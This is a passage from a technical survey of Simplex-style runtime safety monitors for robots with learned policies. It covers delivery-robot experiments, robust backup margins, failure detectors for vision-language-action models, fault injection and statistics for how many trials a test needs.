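| 10 periods (0.5 s) | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| 15 periods (0.75 s) | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

In Gazebo, the robot broke the limit with every look-ahead of up to five periods but stayed within it with ten. In another Gazebo test, which used both backups on a winding path with faults at its outermost points, the deviation reached 0.894 m. The result was worse on the real robot, which strayed more than 11 m from a circle with a radius of 1.1 m when the look-ahead was one period. A backup that takes over outside its region has no guarantee, and it may take a long time to return the robot to the path.

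With either backup alone, ten periods worked on the real robot in 86 interventions. With both backups, the robot broke the limit in 2 of 27 interventions on the widest circle and in 1 of 8 on the tightest. Jäger and colleagues trace these failures to moments when the fast backup took over directly. This is probably because two backups cover more states, so the monitor intervenes later and leaves less room for errors in the model. Adding the second backup gained a few centimetres in the idealised simulation, but on the real robot it used up a margin that each backup still had when used alone.

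With fifteen periods, the robot stayed within 0.68 m in all 70 interventions, though 70 successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 4%. Using fifteen periods also confines the policy to a much narrower strip than the 2 m the requirement allows.

The recoveries took far longer than the offline analysis suggested. In that analysis, the robot reaches the ellipse within 3.5 seconds from every accepted cell. On the tightest circle, with a look-ahead of 15 periods, the fast backup kept control for an average of 12.7 seconds. Part of the difference may come from the return rule, which can require the robot to go deeper into the ellipse. But the monitor checks the curvature of the road only for the worst-case recovery time, so a longer recovery takes the robot onto road whose curvature the monitor has not checked.

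### Computing time and a learned policy

Over 81,749 decisions on the real robot, or about 68 minutes of driving, the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a control period of 50 milliseconds. The real-time reachability check that Musau and colleagues ran on a small racing car usually took about 10 milliseconds, so most of the saving comes from doing the reachability analysis in advance. The monitor's worst case is almost 150 times its average, and Jäger and colleagues say it needs a proper timing analysis.

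Only the last test used a learned policy, a neural network trained by behavioural cloning to imitate recordings of a person driving the robot. The robot followed an urban route three times with both backups and a look-ahead of 12 periods, a value the researchers had not tried on the circles. Its largest lateral errors were 0.37, 0.39 and 0.41 m. The backups intervened three times in total, for at most 1.05 seconds, in a sharp bend near the end. These figures leave out interventions at the start and end of the route, which the researchers attribute to discontinuities there.

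The short interventions are a clear improvement on the 12.45-second timer, but three runs with a competent policy are a weak test of safety. The paper reports no run without the monitor, so we can't tell whether the network alone would have left the permitted strip.

### Which switches the proof covers

Jäger and colleagues claim stability under arbitrary switching inside the ellipse, but their Lyapunov function doesn't cover switches to the learned policy. The two backups don't share one function either, since each has its own ellipse. In the tests with reversed steering, the error starts growing as soon as the policy regains control, and the monitor must intervene again. On the widest real circle, with a look-ahead of ten periods, the researchers counted 25 to 28 interventions for each choice of backups after injecting 5 to 10 faults. This suggests a single fault often caused several takeovers.

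The takeover rule keeps the robot safe during such a cycle, but the monitor skips it for the policy's first command after each return. The ellipse is small compared with the recoverable set, so one bad command from inside the ellipse probably cannot take the robot out of that set, though the proof doesn't establish this.

### Why a longer look-ahead is not a guarantee

A longer look-ahead makes the monitor intervene earlier. If the robot is drifting outwards at 0.5 m/s, looking ahead ten periods instead of one gives the backup an extra 0.45 seconds, or about 0.22 m, which covers some motor delay and wheel slip. But this margin depends on what the policy is doing. If the policy is driving parallel to a straight path, the lateral error is the same after one period as after fifteen, so the longer look-ahead adds no margin, and the backup may still have to recover on a slippery surface from the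 edge of its region.

The longer look-ahead also means that when a later check fails, the backup starts from a state that no check has covered, because the monitor tests only the state at the end of the predicted time. The starting state is usually safer than the predicted one, but not always.

Suppose the robot is 0.90 m from a straight path, moving at 1 m/s and heading away from it at 60 degrees, and the policy turns it back at 4 radians per second. After 0.5 seconds, the robot will be 0.92 m from the path and heading back towards it at about 55 degrees. If the recoverable set contains that state, the monitor accepts the command, even though the robot reaches 1.02 m on the way there and breaks the limit. Checking every intermediate state would prevent this, and the monitor would have ample time to do so because its decisions take hundredths of a millisecond.

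Even then, the horizon of 10 or 15 periods is not derived from the model's actual errors, and a new tyre or wet pavement might require 20. Jäger and colleagues describe their tuning of the horizon as heuristic and want to replace it by adding wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits to the offline verification.

### Estimating the model's error while driving

Other designs have put model error into the proof from the start. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2013), in *L1Simplex*, point out that an ordinary Simplex design can fail after physical damage, because its recoverable set belongs to a machine that no longer exists. Their extended version, *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018), describes the machine as

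rate of change of x = Ax + Bu + f(x, t),

where x is the state, u the command and f everything that the linear model Ax + Bu leaves out. Nobody needs to know f itself, but its size must stay below a known limit, both for the healthy machine and for every failure that the design should survive.

The design adds a component that compares the robot's measured motion with the motion the model predicts for the commands actually sent, then smooths the difference with a low-pass filter. Wang and colleagues prove that the result equals the smoothed f exactly, whatever the policy commands, so a software fault cannot hide a damaged wheel. The backup takes over if this estimate of f exceeds what a healthy robot could produce, even if the robot is still well inside its recoverable set.

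Once in control, the backup subtracts the disturbance estimate from its own command, which cancels most of the disturbance. The remainder can push the machine at most a distance ε from the ideal model's trajectory, and the paper gives a formula for ε. The designer computes an ellipse for the ideal model and shrinks it by ε on all sides. If the backup takes over inside the smaller ellipse, the real machine stays inside the larger one.

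This ε serves the same purpose as the 15 periods, but it follows from stated limits on the error. A faster filter makes ε smaller but brings the backup closer to instability. If ε exceeds the ellipse's smallest half-width, the recoverable set is empty. Wang and colleagues also enlarge the region by combining the ellipses of several backups, as the delivery robot does with its two regions.

In 5,000 simulated runs of an aircraft's pitch motion with a sudden failure, the estimate revealed the failure within 0.2 seconds 99.9% of the time. The proof excludes sensor and motor failures and assumes exact state measurements. A delivery robot that receives its position once a second does not meet that assumption, because each position correction looks like a disturbance. Delays also need separate treatment. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) lists Net-Simplex, a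 variant that handles bounded network delays.

*SL1-Simplex* (2020) applied this approach to a vehicle. It updates the vehicle model from a short stretch of recent sensor data and uses the updated model in a verified speed controller. Experiments on AutoRally, a one-fifth-scale car, covered acceleration and braking but not steering, so they do not show how well the method would keep a robot on its path.

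### A margin that grows along the escape route

A monitor that simulates the backup can add a margin to the simulated path. Van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, assume that disturbances change the state at a rate of at most ξ. If nearby trajectories under the backup separate at a rate of at most L, the real robot after t seconds is no farther from the simulated one than

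(ξ/L)(e^(Lt) − 1).

The monitor accepts an escape route only if every point on it is at least this far inside the safe set. The end point must also be at least this far inside a terminal set that the backup can keep the robot in despite the disturbance.

The formula works for any backup whose L is known, but the bound it gives grows quickly over time. If nearby trajectories approach each other at a rate γ, the bound is instead (ξ/γ)(1 − e^(−γt)), which never exceeds ξ/γ. As a rough illustration, we can treat the delivery robot's error as a single distance and assume that wheel slip pushes it sideways at up to 0.05 m/s, with L and γ both 1 per second.

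| Time into the recovery (s) | Margin if trajectories may separate (m) | Margin if trajectories converge (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 3.5 | 1.61 | 0.05 |

With the general formula, a 3.5-second recovery would need a margin wider than the whole 1 m allowance. If the backup's convergence rate were known, 5 cm would be enough. The delivery robot's offline analysis proves that the backup is contracting inside the ellipse, but not how fast distances shrink, so it can't justify the 5 cm margin.

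A newer version reduces the margin by measuring the disturbance. Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, add an observer that estimates the disturbance from the difference between measured and predicted motion. Its error is at most

e^(−λt)·δ + (ν/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)),

where δ is the largest possible disturbance, ν is the fastest rate at which it can change and λ is the observer's gain. With δ = 0.05 m/s, ν = 0.01 m/s² and λ = 2 per second, the bound falls from 0.05 to 0.011 m/s within a second and then approaches 0.005. The monitor can simulate the backup with the estimated disturbance and needs a margin only for what the estimate may have missed. It has to hold the estimate constant over the whole simulated recovery, however, because it cannot measure the future.

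Both papers test their methods only in simulation. The methods are optimising filters that modify the policy's command, but a Simplex monitor could use the same margins in a yes-or-no check of the escape route.

Berrueta and colleagues derive their margin from the convergence rate and have tested it on a full-scale car. For their simulated quadrotor, a computer verified the tubes around the recovery trajectory by interval arithmetic over 351,654 cells. The tubes allow deviations of up to 0.08 m and contract at 0.14 per second, so the theorem covers a steady drift of at most about 0.01 m/s. The simulated gusts were stronger than that, yet the quadrotor stayed inside its tube in all 20 flights. A certified margin can therefore be much more cautious than necessary, while a tuned one may be too small.

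On the racing car, the monitor switched to the recovery mode eight times during a 30-minute run in the rain at up to 20 m/s. The sum of the sideways error in metres and its rate of change in metres per second was between 0.25 and 0.80 before the switches and below 0.09 after every recovery. Berrueta and colleagues give no limit for the disturbances on the wet track, so these recoveries do not show that the car was within its certified margin.

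The delivery robot's reachability analysis could include such a limit. At each moment of the 3.5 seconds, the program would add a range of possible disturbances to the computed motion and accept only cells from which the robot still reaches the ellipse. Engineers could estimate the range in test drives by recording how far the robot's measured motion departs from the model. Modeling motor delays would require an extra state variable, which increases the number of cells and the computing time. The accepted region would shrink, but a proof would then support the one-period look-ahead as long as the real disturbances stay within the range.

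## Switching when the policy acts on camera images and language

The delivery robot's monitor can check a state using two numbers, the lateral error and the heading error, but a robot that clears a table has no such short list of numbers to check. Its policy may be a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs motions. Many VLAs output a short sequence of actions at a time and receive new images only after the robot has carried out some of them.

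To simulate such a policy beyond one sequence, a monitor would need the cameras' future images. Musau and colleagues had this problem with their camera-steered car. Some researchers train a world model, a network that predicts future images from proposed actions, but its predictions can fail. In a pick-and-place example from *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026), poor actions, which are the ones a monitor has to catch, made the predicted images drift and blur after about 30 frames. The prediction ended with the task completed, which the real physics would not have allowed.

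The monitor also has to know where the obstacles are. If it gets their positions from the policy's own camera, a single fault can mislead both. For example, if the camera keeps sending an old frame that shows free space, both will miss a new obstacle in the arm's path. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which perception leaves a pedestrian out of the scene description. All later reasoning may then be formally correct but based on an incorrect description of the scene.

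Braking is a good backup for a rover but often a poor one for an arm. If an arm stops while pouring, the liquid keeps flowing, and if it stops while pressing on something fragile, it keeps pressing. Once the gripper has dropped a cup, no controller can undo it. Braking does work for collisions in free space, where an arm moving at 0.5 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² stops within 2.5 cm.

### Which checks still work

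Checks that use only the commands the policy has already proposed work as before, because they treat the policy as a black box anyway.

| Check | What it needs from the policy | Usable with a VLA? |
|---|---|---|
| Next command, then the backup | the command | yes |
| Proposed sequence, then the backup | the sequence | yes, up to the length of the sequence |
| Worst case over all permitted commands | limits on the commands | yes, but conservative |
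| Simulating the policy for several seconds | its future images | no |

The last row rules out the return condition Phan and colleagues use for their pendulum and limits gatekeeper to switching times within the proposed sequence. All four rows also require the monitor to have the robot's state and a backup controller it can simulate.

Suppose the rover is at rest 0.80 m from a wall and the policy proposes eight commands of 0.1 s each: full acceleration for five periods, then constant speed for three. After all eight, it has covered 0.44 m and needs another 0.2 m to brake, so it would stop 0.16 m from the wall, closer than the required 0.21 m. If it braked after seven commands, it would stop 0.24 m away. A monitor that checks every shorter version of the sequence can therefore accept the first seven commands followed by braking, and replace this plan if a new sequence passes in the meantime.

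The monitor and the backup controller need their own loop, faster than the policy's. RynnVLA-002, the VLA that Sun and colleagues tested, took 0.61 s per step on average, and at top speed the rover covers 0.49 m in that time.

### A pendulum and a rover with neural networks

Nesti and colleagues tested their design, which uses two isolated virtual machines, on two real systems. Neither network steers by camera, and the rover's monitor doesn't use the camera.

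The pendulum is a pole that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm. The policy is a network with 769 parameters that an evolutionary algorithm trained in simulation. The backup is a linear controller that should recover from any state inside a large ellipse, xᵀPx < 1, found by an optimiser. The monitor computes xᵀPx every 2 milliseconds. It switches to the backup when the value reaches 1 and returns control to the policy when the value falls below 0.1, which is about a third of the distance from the ellipse's centre to its edge.

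Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the state one step ahead. They left the prediction out because timing was tight and the ellipse is much smaller than the true recoverable set, and they saw no failures from omitting it. Computing xᵀPx took less than 0.4 microseconds, so a simple prediction would probably have fitted into the control period, although commands from the network took up to 3.976 of its 4 milliseconds to arrive. To check the ellipse, they sampled its boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5% and found no unrecoverable state, though they note that sampling can't prove there is none.

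The second machine is a wheeled rover that drives along a 20 m corridor. Its network reads three distances from a lidar (a laser scanner). The camera is only used to recognise a QR code at the end. The monitor and the backup also use the lidar but never the camera, because lidar measures distance directly and certified models exist. The monitor defines three zones around the rover. The backup limits the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the next. In the innermost zone, it stops the rover until a person confirms that the network may continue.

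The researchers set the zones by experiment because the wheels slip on the corridor floor. They drove the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s and checked that it stopped in time. They made the side zones smaller because the corridor is only about 2 m wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. The side zones are adequate for the network's normal limit of 1 m/s, but not necessarily for 3 m/s. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar period. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the zones slowed the rover in the bends and it reached the end without a stop. These tests support the design, but the rover has no proven recoverable set.

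### Learned takeover signals

When nobody can compute a recoverable set, a network can learn to estimate the danger. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *Recovery RL*, train such a network on examples of constraint violations, before the robot learns its task. For a state and a proposed action, the network estimates a discounted probability of a later violation. Its training target is

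c + (1 − c)·γ·Q(next state, next action),

where c is 1 if the violation happens now and 0 otherwise, γ is a discount factor below 1, and Q is the network's own estimate one step later. If Q exceeds a threshold ε, a second learned policy, trained to reduce Q, takes over for that step.

The discount factor γ and the threshold ε determine how early the recovery policy takes over. A violation that is certain to occur in n steps has the value γⁿ. With γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, the recovery policy takes over five steps before the violation, because 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 is above the threshold and 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26 is below it. This calculation does not guarantee that five steps are enough to recover.

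*Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies a related idea to a fast four-legged robot. A network estimates whether the agile policy will reach its goal without a collision. If it predicts failure, a learned recovery policy takes over, and the same network helps choose the velocity that policy should follow. Another network estimates distances to obstacles from depth-camera images. Because the takeover signal, the backup and the perception are all learned, the evidence for the system's safety comes from tests.

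The estimate also applies to only one policy. In an ordinary Simplex design, engineers can replace the policy without repeating the proof. Here, a new policy may fail in other places, so the network that predicts its failures needs new data.

### Monitors for vision-language-action models

Four studies from 2026 add monitors to vision-language-action (VLA) models without retraining them. All four use LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and only one also tests on a real robot.

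*SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) uses two signals. The first is used to choose actions. The VLA, π0, proposes ten action sequences from the same images, a small network predicts how far each deviates from what a human expert would have done, and the robot follows the one with the smallest predicted deviation. The second signal, used to monitor the situation, is the distance between the VLA's current internal activations and their average during successful runs, relative to their usual spread. If this distance exceeds a threshold, the robot pauses. The pause is a simple stop that nobody has verified for the task.

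For π0 on tasks with different objects, this distance was larger for the failed run than for the successful one in 92% of pairs. In a separate test on spatial tasks, the two signals combined scored only 57% on tasks of a previously seen kind, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy can also mislead when failures are rare. OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA, failed in only 26 of 600 runs, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have classified 95.7% of runs correctly, compared with 93.4% for the actual monitor.

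On a real UR5 arm, Lyu and colleagues provoked failures at the edge of the workspace. Without the monitor, all 20 runs ended in a protective stop by the arm's own safety system. With the monitor, the arm paused in time in 16 runs and needed the protective stop in the other four. With so few runs, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

Sun and colleagues check each action sequence before the robot carries it out. They trained a network to classify sequences as valid or invalid. The labels came from reinforcement learning that penalized collisions and dropped objects. On test data, the network let through 2.0% of the invalid sequences and rejected 4.9% of the valid ones. If 5% of sequences are invalid, as in the original training data, about half of its rejections are false alarms.

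After a rejection, the fallback is the same unverified VLA, which proposes another sequence. If five proposals in a row fail, the robot carries out the rejected sequence with the highest predicted value. The monitor does not check any sequences during the first 20 steps of a run.

*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares what the camera images show with what the joint sensors and recent commands imply. If the gripper has moved but the image hasn't changed, the image is probably old. The hand-written rules need no training. When a disturbance still leaves enough information, the system repairs the image or carries out fewer actions before checking the camera again. If the image stays frozen, the system may make one small reverse movement, then holds the arm still and keeps the last gripper command so the arm doesn't drop what it is carrying.

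In 2,000 simulated runs with a frozen image, the system always stopped the arm, on average within two further actions. Without the stopping rule, the arm carried out 259 more actions. Yu and colleagues state that their stopping rule does not formally guarantee that the arm avoids collisions, and they tested only the kinds of disturbance they had designed the rules to handle.

In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026), a small network uses the VLA's internal features to estimate the probability that the run will fail. When the estimate exceeds a threshold between 0.90 and 0.99, depending on the VLA, a hand-written controller replays the arm's recent motion in reverse. It reverses the motion the sensors measured, since a blocked arm may not have moved as the policy commanded. The policy then tries again from the earlier position. The reversal is neither learned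 nor verified. It doesn't put displaced objects back, and it may push them further.

Two of their settings would be mistakes in a safety monitor. After each retreat, the trigger stays off for a fixed period (50 steps in the main tests), and after three retreats it stays off for the rest of the run. Both rules guarantee the policy time in control regardless of what it does, like the timer that would have let the rover drive too close to the wall. The rules make sense here because the aim is to finish the task within a limited number of steps.

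| System | Policy and test (simulated) | Success without it (%) | Success with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, action ranking | π0, object tasks | 56 | 73 |
| Sun and colleagues | RynnVLA-002, average of four task sets | 30.8 | 37.6 |
| Yu and colleagues | π0, pattern laid over the images | 49.3 | 90.3 |
| Yu and colleagues | π0, images three frames late | 76.2 | 86.0 |
| Landeg and Tambe | SmolVLA, long tasks | 61.0 | 68.4 |
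| Landeg and Tambe | π0.5, long tasks | 94.7 | 96.3 |

These figures measure task success, so a missed grasp counts the same as a broken cup. False alarms also reduce success. When Landeg and Tambe lowered the threshold for π0.5 to 0.90 and allowed long retreats, the success rate fell to 92.8%, below the rate for the policy alone.

### Bounding false alarms and missed alarms

Conformal prediction uses past data to set a threshold and bounds how often a new case will exceed it. Of the four monitors above, only the one by Lyu and colleagues uses this method, which they apply to the predicted deviation from the expert. On data held back from training, they subtract each predicted deviation from the true one, sort the differences, and add the value at the 90% position to every later prediction. With 99 examples, that is the 90th smallest difference. The true deviation in a new case then stays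 below the corrected prediction at least 90% of the time, if the new case comes from the same distribution as the old ones.

This guarantee holds for one randomly sampled sequence, but the robot follows the best-looking of ten. In the worst case, ten chances of 10% each add up to 100%, so the bound gives no assurance about the chosen sequence. The bound also concerns resemblance to an expert rather than safety. The distance signal that pauses the robot has no such bound.

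Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, train a failure detector using only labels of whether each whole run succeeded or failed. The training pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest in a successful one. It also pushes the scores after the sharpest increase above those before it, so the detector learns when a run went wrong without anyone marking the moment. They then use only successful runs to set an alarm threshold that varies over the run, which guarantees that at most a chosen share of new successful runs triggers an alarm. The guarantee does not limit how many failures the detector misses.

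For safety, the threshold has to be set from failed runs. The designer records the highest score in each of n failed runs, up to the last moment at which the backup could still have helped, and chooses a tolerated miss rate α. The threshold is the k-th smallest of these scores, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. A new failure of the same kind then stays below the threshold with probability at most α. A miss rate of 5% requires at least 19 failed runs, and a rate of 0.1% requires 999. Landeg and Tambe had 135 failures of π0.5 in their held-out data, so this method could bound the miss rate at about 0.7% at best. At the threshold they used, the detector flagged 80% of these failures and raised false alarms in 2.0% of successful runs. At a threshold of 0.9, it flagged 96% of the failures and raised false alarms in 6.1% of successful runs.

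The main difficulty is knowing the last moment when an alarm could still have helped. To find it, a designer needs a backup controller and some way to establish what that controller can recover from. An alarm after that moment counts as a detection in most published figures, but it doesn't protect the robot. The bound also stops holding when the failures change, for example after an update to the policy or a move to another kitchen.

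### Policies with a separate, stronger backup

Some designs give such a policy a backup that doesn't depend on it. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) puts a two-way Simplex switch, modelled on the one by Phan and colleagues, around LMDrive, a VLA that drives a simulated car. If the monitor finds that the planned path leaves a safety envelope, the CARLA simulator's rule-based driver takes over. This driver knows the detailed map and the true positions of all other road users, which no real car does. It is simple and predictable, but it has no proof of safety.

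A proof is possible when the requirement is geometric. According to Yu and colleagues, *VLSA*, by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), puts a barrier-function layer behind a VLA to enforce explicit collision constraints. Such a layer can guarantee that the arm avoids the obstacles in its model, as long as their positions are right and the arm follows its commands. It doesn't prevent the arm from picking up the wrong bottle. *RusTReach*, which Zheng and colleagues cite, combines real-time reachability with a learned navigation policy and a symbolic planner. The delivery robot of Jäger and colleagues comes closest to a full Simplex design with a learned policy on a real road, since reachability analysis supports both its backups. Its guarantee covers distance from the path but not obstacles, and the proof had the gaps described earlier.

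### Whether this is still Simplex

Nesti and colleagues take a broad view of what can trigger the switch. They describe Simplex as adaptable to different monitoring methods, list warnings of a cyber-attack as one possible trigger, and plan to investigate uncertainty estimates and detectors for unfamiliar or manipulated inputs. The case for this view is that many failures of a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, such as misreading an instruction, can't be described by inequalities over positions and speeds. A learned signal may still detect them, and a monitor that catches most of them is better than none. The system also keeps the Simplex structure of an untrusted policy, a monitor and a simpler fallback.

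Zheng and colleagues take a strict view in their research agenda, where the definition of runtime assurance includes a verified safe controller, such as one for emergency braking or a safe hover. They accept that tests may help to set the threshold at which the controller takes over, but argue that a threshold found by testing isn't a guarantee and shouldn't replace a proven constraint. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026), which is about conversational systems, also defines runtime assurance as switching to a verified controller. It contrasts this with the "supervisors" of the language-model literature, which are often just other models that critique the output.

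The strict view is more convincing about the name, because people who read that a robot has a Simplex architecture will expect it to stay safe however badly the policy behaves. Meeting that expectation requires a recoverable set and a backup controller that keeps the robot inside it. A detector that reads the policy's own activations can't ensure this, because a fault or attack that changes the policy also changes the detector's input.

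The disagreement is smaller in practice, because a statistical alarm can work inside a certified design. Extra takeovers are safe, so the monitor may switch to the backup whenever the certified condition requires it or the alarm sounds, and return control to the learned policy only when the condition permits it and the alarm is off. On a robot arm, the certified part could use a separate distance sensor to brake before a collision, and the alarm could stop the arm when a grasp seems to be going wrong. Even if the alarm never sounds, the certified protection against collisions still holds.

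## Testing and tuning the switching rule

Testers should take several measures from the same runs, because a bad system can score well on any single measure. For example, a rover whose backup controller parks it in front of a wall and never returns control will pass every safety test but never reach its target.

| Measure | How a bad system gets a good value | Measure that reveals the problem |
|---|---|---|
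| Safety violations | The backup keeps the robot parked | Task completion |
| Share of time under the learned policy | The monitor never intervenes | Safety violations |
| Number of switches | The backup takes over once and drives forever | Time per intervention |
| Time per intervention | Control returns after every period and is lost again | Number of switches |
| Missed takeovers | The monitor takes over whenever an obstacle is in sight | Needless takeovers |
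| Needless takeovers | The monitor waits until a collision is unavoidable | Missed takeovers |
| Task completion | The robot reaches its target by scraping along walls | Safety violations |

A takeover is missed if the robot leaves the recoverable set while the policy is driving, even if it avoids a collision afterwards. A takeover is needless if the policy would have stayed safe on its own. In simulation, testers can check this by saving the state at each takeover and letting the policy continue from there with the monitor off. Some needless takeovers are unavoidable, because the monitor can't predict that a robot heading for a post is about to swerve.

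Using the high-performance, untrusted controller more often does not always improve driving. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) trained two switching rules for a simulated car that follows another car. The rule rewarded for using the untrusted controller used it 65.3% of the time. The rule rewarded for staying in a zone behind the leader used it 5.6% of the time, presumably because the backup was at least as good at holding that position.

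A count of violations also leaves out near misses, so Miller and colleagues recorded the shortest time to collision in each run. In a simulation of four aircraft following a leader, two switching rules had no violations, but the shortest time to collision was 0.95 milliseconds under one and 212 milliseconds under the other.

Averages over time also depend on the route. If a robot drives for an hour on an empty road and crosses one junction, the policy can be in control 99% of the time even if the monitor fails at the junction. Testers should therefore also report results for each time the robot approaches an obstacle.

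### Fault injection

A competent policy rarely brings the robot to the edge of the recoverable set, so ordinary driving hardly tests the monitor. In fault injection, testers deliberately make a component misbehave.

| Fault | What it tests | Does the safety proof cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed commands, or full power towards an obstacle | The margin in the takeover condition | yes |
| Output frozen at one value | Repeated takeovers and returns | yes |
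| Random commands | States that the policy would not normally visit | yes |
| Policy's commands late or missing | The rule for missed deadlines | yes, if the design has such a rule |
| Monitor or backup runs late | The timing assumption | no |
| Sensor readings frozen, delayed or wrong | Whether one fault misleads policy, monitor and backup together | only up to the assumed error |
| Less grip or weaker motors | The model of the robot | only up to the assumed error |

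If a fault that the proof covers leads the robot to violate its safety requirement, the code, the model or the proof contains an error. For faults that the proof doesn't cover, testers increase the severity step by step until the robot violates the requirement, which shows how much margin the design has.

A frozen controller output is a useful test fault because it is still there when control returns from the backup. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) tried this in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* on a simulated pair of connected water tanks. When the high-performance controller kept the inflow at zero, the backup periodically refilled the tanks, each time as late as the refilling deadline allowed. When the controller kept the inflow high, control switched rapidly back and forth with the tanks nearly full. A fault that ended before control returned would not have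 revealed this chattering.

Testers need to choose timing faults carefully. Suppose the simulated rover drives at a wall at 0.8 m/s, and its monitor uses the two-period rule, which requires 0.57 m between the rover and the wall at that speed. In the worst case, the rover is 0.57 m away at one check and 0.49 m away at the next, when the monitor selects the backup. The rover needs 0.2 m to brake and 0.2 m of clearance, so the backup's first command can arrive at most 0.11 s late.

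Injecting a delay of 0.12 s should make the rover break its clearance rule, but only if the last successful check happens between 0.57 and 0.576 m from the wall. With random starting positions, this happens in about 7.5% of approaches, so testers would need 39 approaches for a 95% chance of seeing a violation. One approach is enough if they choose a starting position that puts the last successful check in that range.

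### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of all trials. It then passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Failure rates for which this probability is below 5% are hard to reconcile with a perfect test record. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If none of n trials fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which gives 3% for 100 trials, 1% for 300 and 0.1% for 3,000. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 trials. Engineers who then fix the fault have a new system and must start counting again.

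The trials must also resemble the situations the robot will meet, and each one must test the switch. In the urban test of Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot, the backups intervened only three times. Three successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% at 95% confidence (the approximation 3/n works only for larger n).

Tests alone can't establish very low failure rates. Hobbs and colleagues cite commercial aviation's requirement that the worst failures be "extremely improbable", or about one in a billion flight hours. Testers would need three billion failure-free flight hours to show this, or about 340,000 years. A proof can cover every state in the model, so tests can concentrate on whether the model and the code match the real robot.

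### Searching for the least intrusive safe rule

Engineers usually write the takeover condition by hand and adjust its margins. Miller and colleagues instead treat the choice between the two controllers as an optimisation problem. The robot has n possible states, and at each step the switching rule selects either the untrusted controller or the backup. The reward is 1 for each step under the untrusted controller and 0 for each step under the backup. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count less, so the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ).

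To make the rule safe, Miller and colleagues replace the reward in every unsafe state with a penalty of

−1 / (γⁿ(1 − γ)).

This penalty is large enough because at least one optimal rule depends only on the current state. Under such a rule, a robot that ever becomes unsafe does so within its first n steps, since after that it only repeats states. Even after n steps of discounting, the penalty is at least as large as all the rewards the robot could earn. Miller and colleagues prove that, if any safe rule exists, the optimal rule under the changed rewards is safe and makes the most use of the untrusted controller.

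But the formula is impractical for most robots. With γ = 0.995 and a coarse grid of 10,000 states for the cart, the penalty is about 10²⁴. Miller and colleagues therefore replace the number of states, n, with the number of steps in a training run. For runs of 400 steps, this gives a penalty of about 1,500, compared with a maximum total reward of 200.

One study used reinforcement learning to train a neural network as the switching rule and compared it with a rule based on reachability analysis. The reachability rule computes where the untrusted controller could take the vehicle and switches if that region touches an unsafe state. All the untrusted controllers were conventional. In the aircraft scenario, a follower flies just behind and below a leader and has to avoid the leader, the ground and buildings. The percentages below are averages over 100 random scenarios, and the decision times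 come from separate runs.

| Scenario | Untrusted controller in use, reachability rule (%) | Untrusted controller in use, learned rule (%) | Decision time, reachability rule (ms) | Decision time, learned rule (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 19.5 | 65.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| Vehicle following a leader | 7.4 | 56.6 | 40 | 3.3 |
| The same with an obstacle | 77.9 | 52.5 | 97 | 3.4 |
| Aircraft near the ground | 48.1 | 89.0 | 193 | 3.8 |
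| Four followers | 53.8 | 46.8 | 876 | 6.2 |

The learned rule was much faster, and it used the untrusted controller more in three of the five scenarios. Miller and colleagues attribute the results in the other two to training that produced a safe rule but not the best one.

Neither rule violated safety in these runs, but the learned rule has not been proven safe. The theorem applies to the best possible rule, which reinforcement learning only approximates. Miller and colleagues chose the best-performing network among those that had been safe in evaluation, and 100 scenarios without a failure support a failure rate of at most 3%. The comparison also favors the learned rule, because in every scenario except cruise control the reachability rule checked only for unsafe states, while a Simplex monitor checks for unrecoverable ones.

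The optimal rule also relies on the untrusted controller for safety. Miller and colleagues give an example with two safe states, A and B. The untrusted controller moves the machine from A to B and back again, while the backup keeps it in A but would crash the machine if switched on in B. A Simplex monitor never allows the machine to enter B, so the untrusted controller never gets control. The optimal rule leaves the untrusted controller in control all the time, which is safe only as long as that controller keeps returning the machine to A. If engineers retrain the controller, or an attacker changes it, the rule may no longer be safe.

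Maderbacher and colleagues reduce needless takeovers while keeping the safety proof. When a command would take the machine out of the set of states known to be recoverable, their program tries to prove that the backup could recover from the new state and nearby states. If the proof succeeds, the program adds these states to the set, and the monitor no longer intervenes there. If it fails, the program can search for a short sequence of commands that leads back to the set and add that sequence to the backup.

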